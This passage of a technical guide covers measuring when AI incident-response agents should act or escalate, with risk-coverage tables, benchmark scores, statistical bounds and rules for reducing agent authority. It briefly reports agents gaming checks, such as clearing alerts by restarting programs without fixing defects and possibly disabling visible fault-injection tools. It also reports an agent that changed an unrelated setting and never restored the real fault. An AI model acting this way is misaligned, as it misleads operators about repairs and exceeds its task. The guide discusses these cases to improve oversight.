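| Agent acts if confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong | Risk | Wrong among familiar incidents handled | Wrong among new incidents handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
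| 95% | 40% | 3 | 7.5% | 0 of 36 | 3 of 4 |
| 90% | 60% | 4 | 6.7% | 1 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 10 | 12.5% | 2 of 68 | 8 of 12 |
| 0% (always acts) | 100% | 20 | 20% | 4 of 75 | 16 of 25 |

At a threshold of 90%, the agent handles 60 incidents and gets four wrong. Three of those errors are among the four new incidents it handles. If a wrong repair is as bad as four escalations, acting on those four incidents is as bad as 12 escalations, while escalating them would take only four. The average error rate of 6.7% makes the threshold look better than it is for new incidents, because most of the incidents handled are familiar.

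A stricter threshold doesn't help either. Raising it to 95% removes 20 familiar incidents, 19 of them diagnosed correctly, but leaves all three errors on new ones, so the risk rises to 7.5%. A curve can take this shape when look-alikes receive the highest confidence. The team needs more evidence about each incident or a tighter limit on what the agent can change.

A system in production shows why a team should report errors and refusals together. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which finds the switch or cable behind a network failure in Microsoft's data centres. CoreSec combines evidence by fixed rules and gives no verdict when essential evidence is missing or conflicting. Earlier systems picked whichever component had the highest score, so they named one even when the network wasn't at fault, and 18% to 22% of their attributions were false positives.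 Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, CoreSec brought that rate below 1%. It gave no verdict in 10% of incidents at first and in 1.5% over the latest six months.

Gaikwad and Pandey count each refusal as a missed diagnosis, so CoreSec can't improve its results by refusing to answer. But their figures don't separate new kinds of failure from familiar ones, so the average error rate could be very low even if the rate on new kinds is high.

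### What public tests measure

Public tests can help a team choose a model, but none of the three below was designed to measure whether an agent stops when it should.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems and their stored telemetry. Depending on the question, the agent must name one or more of the faulty component, the reason for the failure, and the time it began, to within a minute. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) provides the newer scores in the table. It tested GPT-5.5 in OpsHarness, a system that learns from its past diagnoses.

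*ITBench* started with 102 scenarios covering reliability, security and costs. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 reliability tasks. Each task is a saved snapshot of a Kubernetes incident, and the agent lists the components that caused the incident. SREGym has 90 problems in live applications, and the agent must both diagnose and repair the fault.

| Test | Early score, now history | Score in 2026 | Credit for a justified refusal |
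|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 11.3% (January 2025) | 73%, 64% and 37% on the three systems | None |
| ITBench | 11.4% of reliability scenarios resolved (2025) | 56.2% on ITBench-AA | None |
| SREGym | – | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired; 53.7% with unrelated background faults | Not enough to pass |

The two columns of scores aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and test cases changed along with the models. The ITBench-AA score is from GPT-5.6 Sol, which leads Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, just ahead of Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. The leader in May, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. The SREGym scores are for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may well do better.

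An easier test already leaves little room for improvement. On Edge Delta's *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?*, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon found the code change behind the failure in every trial of 36 scenarios.

OpsHarness's OpenRCA scores depend heavily on familiarity with each system. It learned from the earliest 80% of each system's cases and was tested on the rest. Without that learning, GPT-5.5's scores fell from 73%, 64% and 37% to 55%, 46% and 27%. The test sets are also small. Every telecom score is a multiple of one-eleventh, so the 73% is probably 8 cases out of 11.

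SREGym reports its results by type of problem, so readers can see the effect of averaging across types. The table shows how often each agent diagnosed the problem correctly when there were no background faults.

| Agent and model | From older tests (34) | New but similar (43) | New kinds of failure (13) | All 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 81.4% | 38.5% | 72.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.5% | 78.3% | 25.6% | 70.0% |
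| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6% | 62.8% | 33.3% | 61.5% |

Claude Code misdiagnosed most of the new kinds of failure, which can't be seen from its average of 72.6%. These problems are new to public tests, but the models may have encountered them before. They also include hardware faults and combinations of faults that may simply be harder to diagnose. The drop in performance therefore doesn't measure how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity.

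SREGym's background faults are brief, harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers. They lowered every agent's rate of correct diagnosis, because agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, a shop's front end had lost the address of the shopping-cart service. Clark and colleagues describe how the agent Stratus noticed an unrelated low memory limit on the product catalogue, changed it, and never restored the address.

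An agent that refuses to guess gains nothing on any of these tests. On OpenRCA, an answer scores zero if it names the wrong number of causes, and a refusal names none. On ITBench-AA, an answer scores zero if it misses any cause, and otherwise its score is the share of listed components that are real causes. An agent that equally suspects two components, only one of which is at fault, is guaranteed 0.5 if it lists both but gets zero if it says it can't decide.

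SREGym's grader uses nine yes-or-no questions, and an agent normally needs seven points to pass. A refusal could earn the three points for not blaming the wrong component or fault, and perhaps a fourth for describing the symptoms. Every problem has a real fault to find, so refusing is never the intended answer.

A team can rescore such tests for its own use. Suppose agent A gets 60 of 100 problems right and 40 wrong, while agent B gets 55 right, 5 wrong and escalates 40. A has higher overall accuracy, but with one point for a right answer, none for an escalation and minus three for a wrong answer, A scores −60 and B scores 40. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) notes that a pooled score also depends on choices in the code, such as which cases count and what happens when a method fails. The team should check that the code doesn't drop refusals or treat them as crashes.

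A newer version, OpenRCA 2.0, also grades the chain of causes. According to *DataTrace* (2026), OpenRCA 2.0's developers report that many correct identifications lack support. A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct either. On SREGym, agents repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, sometimes by matching a symptom to a common fix.

### How many incidents it takes

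Suppose an agent makes no confident errors on *n* new incidents. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

With 300 new incidents, the bound is about 1%. The table shows how long a team would wait at the rates from Microsoft's email service, which had 653 incidents a year, 25% of them new.

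| New incidents without a confident error | Upper bound on the error rate | Total incidents needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 120 | 2 months |
| 60 | 4.9% | 240 | 4 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,200 | 22 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12,000 | 18 years |

One confident error would lengthen the wait to almost three years, because the team would need about 473 new incidents to reach the 1% bound.

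Even 22 months is too long for most teams, because they will probably change the model, the prompts or the service before then. Results from the old version are still useful evidence about the new one, but they no longer support the same bound. The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. If one unfamiliar fault sets off 20 alerts in a day, those alerts should count as one new incident.

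CoreSec's 700,000 incidents in three years average about 640 a day, nearly as many as the email service had in a year. An operator of that size can measure rare errors directly. A smaller team might accept the 5% bound for repairs it can easily undo, and keep human approval for the rest.

### What injected faults can add

A team can collect cases faster by causing failures in a test copy of the service. The team then knows what caused each failure, can repeat the test after every update, and can create the paired cases and missing-evidence cases that real records lack.

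The injected fault should be a real defect. Some tools only imitate symptoms, for example by dropping network traffic, so the only fix is to turn off the tool. SREGym mostly injects faults an engineer could find and correct, such as a wrong port number. It also hides the fault-injection software to keep an agent from finding and disabling it. Clark and colleagues cite evidence that an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert without fixing the defect.

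But 300 injected faults without a confident error support the 1% bound only for faults chosen in the same way, and future incidents don't come from a list that engineers wrote. Such a list would include the attack on the email service, for instance, only if someone had already thought of it.

The list can also be narrower than it looks. SREGym's software can produce 3,623 combinations of a fault and a component, and its 90 problems cover about 2.5% of them. But 3,475 of the combinations come from applying the same 25 general Kubernetes faults to 139 targets, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 288 from those 25 types. Once the agent can recognise a missing setting in one service, finding the same fault in another is a weak test of how it handles something new.

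Injected faults are better for finding weaknesses than for proving their absence. If an agent confidently misdiagnoses three of 20 look-alike pairs, the team has found an important weakness without waiting two years. If it passes all 20, the team has a reason to start a shadow run, which is still needed.

### After deployment

Once the agent is in use, the team should keep measuring risk and coverage for familiar and new incidents, including a random sample of those the agent closed as routine. It should also record how often engineers reject the agent's proposals and how often an alert returns after a repair. The agent's own actions can distort these records. Gaikwad and Pandey stopped using several signals in CoreSec's decisions because those signals created feedback loops with CoreSec. An agent that restarts crashing processes could similarly lower the crash count the team uses to judge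 it.

Some changes should reduce the agent's authority before anyone has proved that it got worse.

| Sign | Possible meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A confident wrong diagnosis of a new failure, even a harmless one | Other failures may look familiar to the agent in the same way | Require approval for that type of repair |
| The same alert keeps returning after repairs | The agent is treating a symptom | Stop automatic repairs for that alert |
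| The share of new incidents rises | Past results no longer match current conditions | Require approval for more repairs and recheck confidence |
| Escalations rise sharply | Telemetry is missing, or the service has changed | Pause automatic repairs until someone finds the reason |
| Escalations fall sharply after a model update | The new model may act more readily | Return to a shadow run and repeat the tests |
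| Engineers almost never reject a proposal | The agent is very good, or nobody is checking | Have a second engineer review a sample |

Monthly error counts are too noisy to replace these rules. At a 90% threshold, the agent in the risk-coverage example would handle about 33 of the email service's incidents a month and get about 2.2 wrong. A rule that reduced the agent's authority after five errors in a month would trigger by chance about once a year. If the error rate doubled, the rule would still fail to trigger in more than half of months.

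It makes sense to remove the agent's authority quickly and restore it slowly, because an unnecessary reduction only adds escalations, while a delay in removing authority can allow more wrong repairs. The team can restore authority for one type of repair at a time, after the agent has passed the tests again. Those tests should include a new pair based on the failure that misled it.
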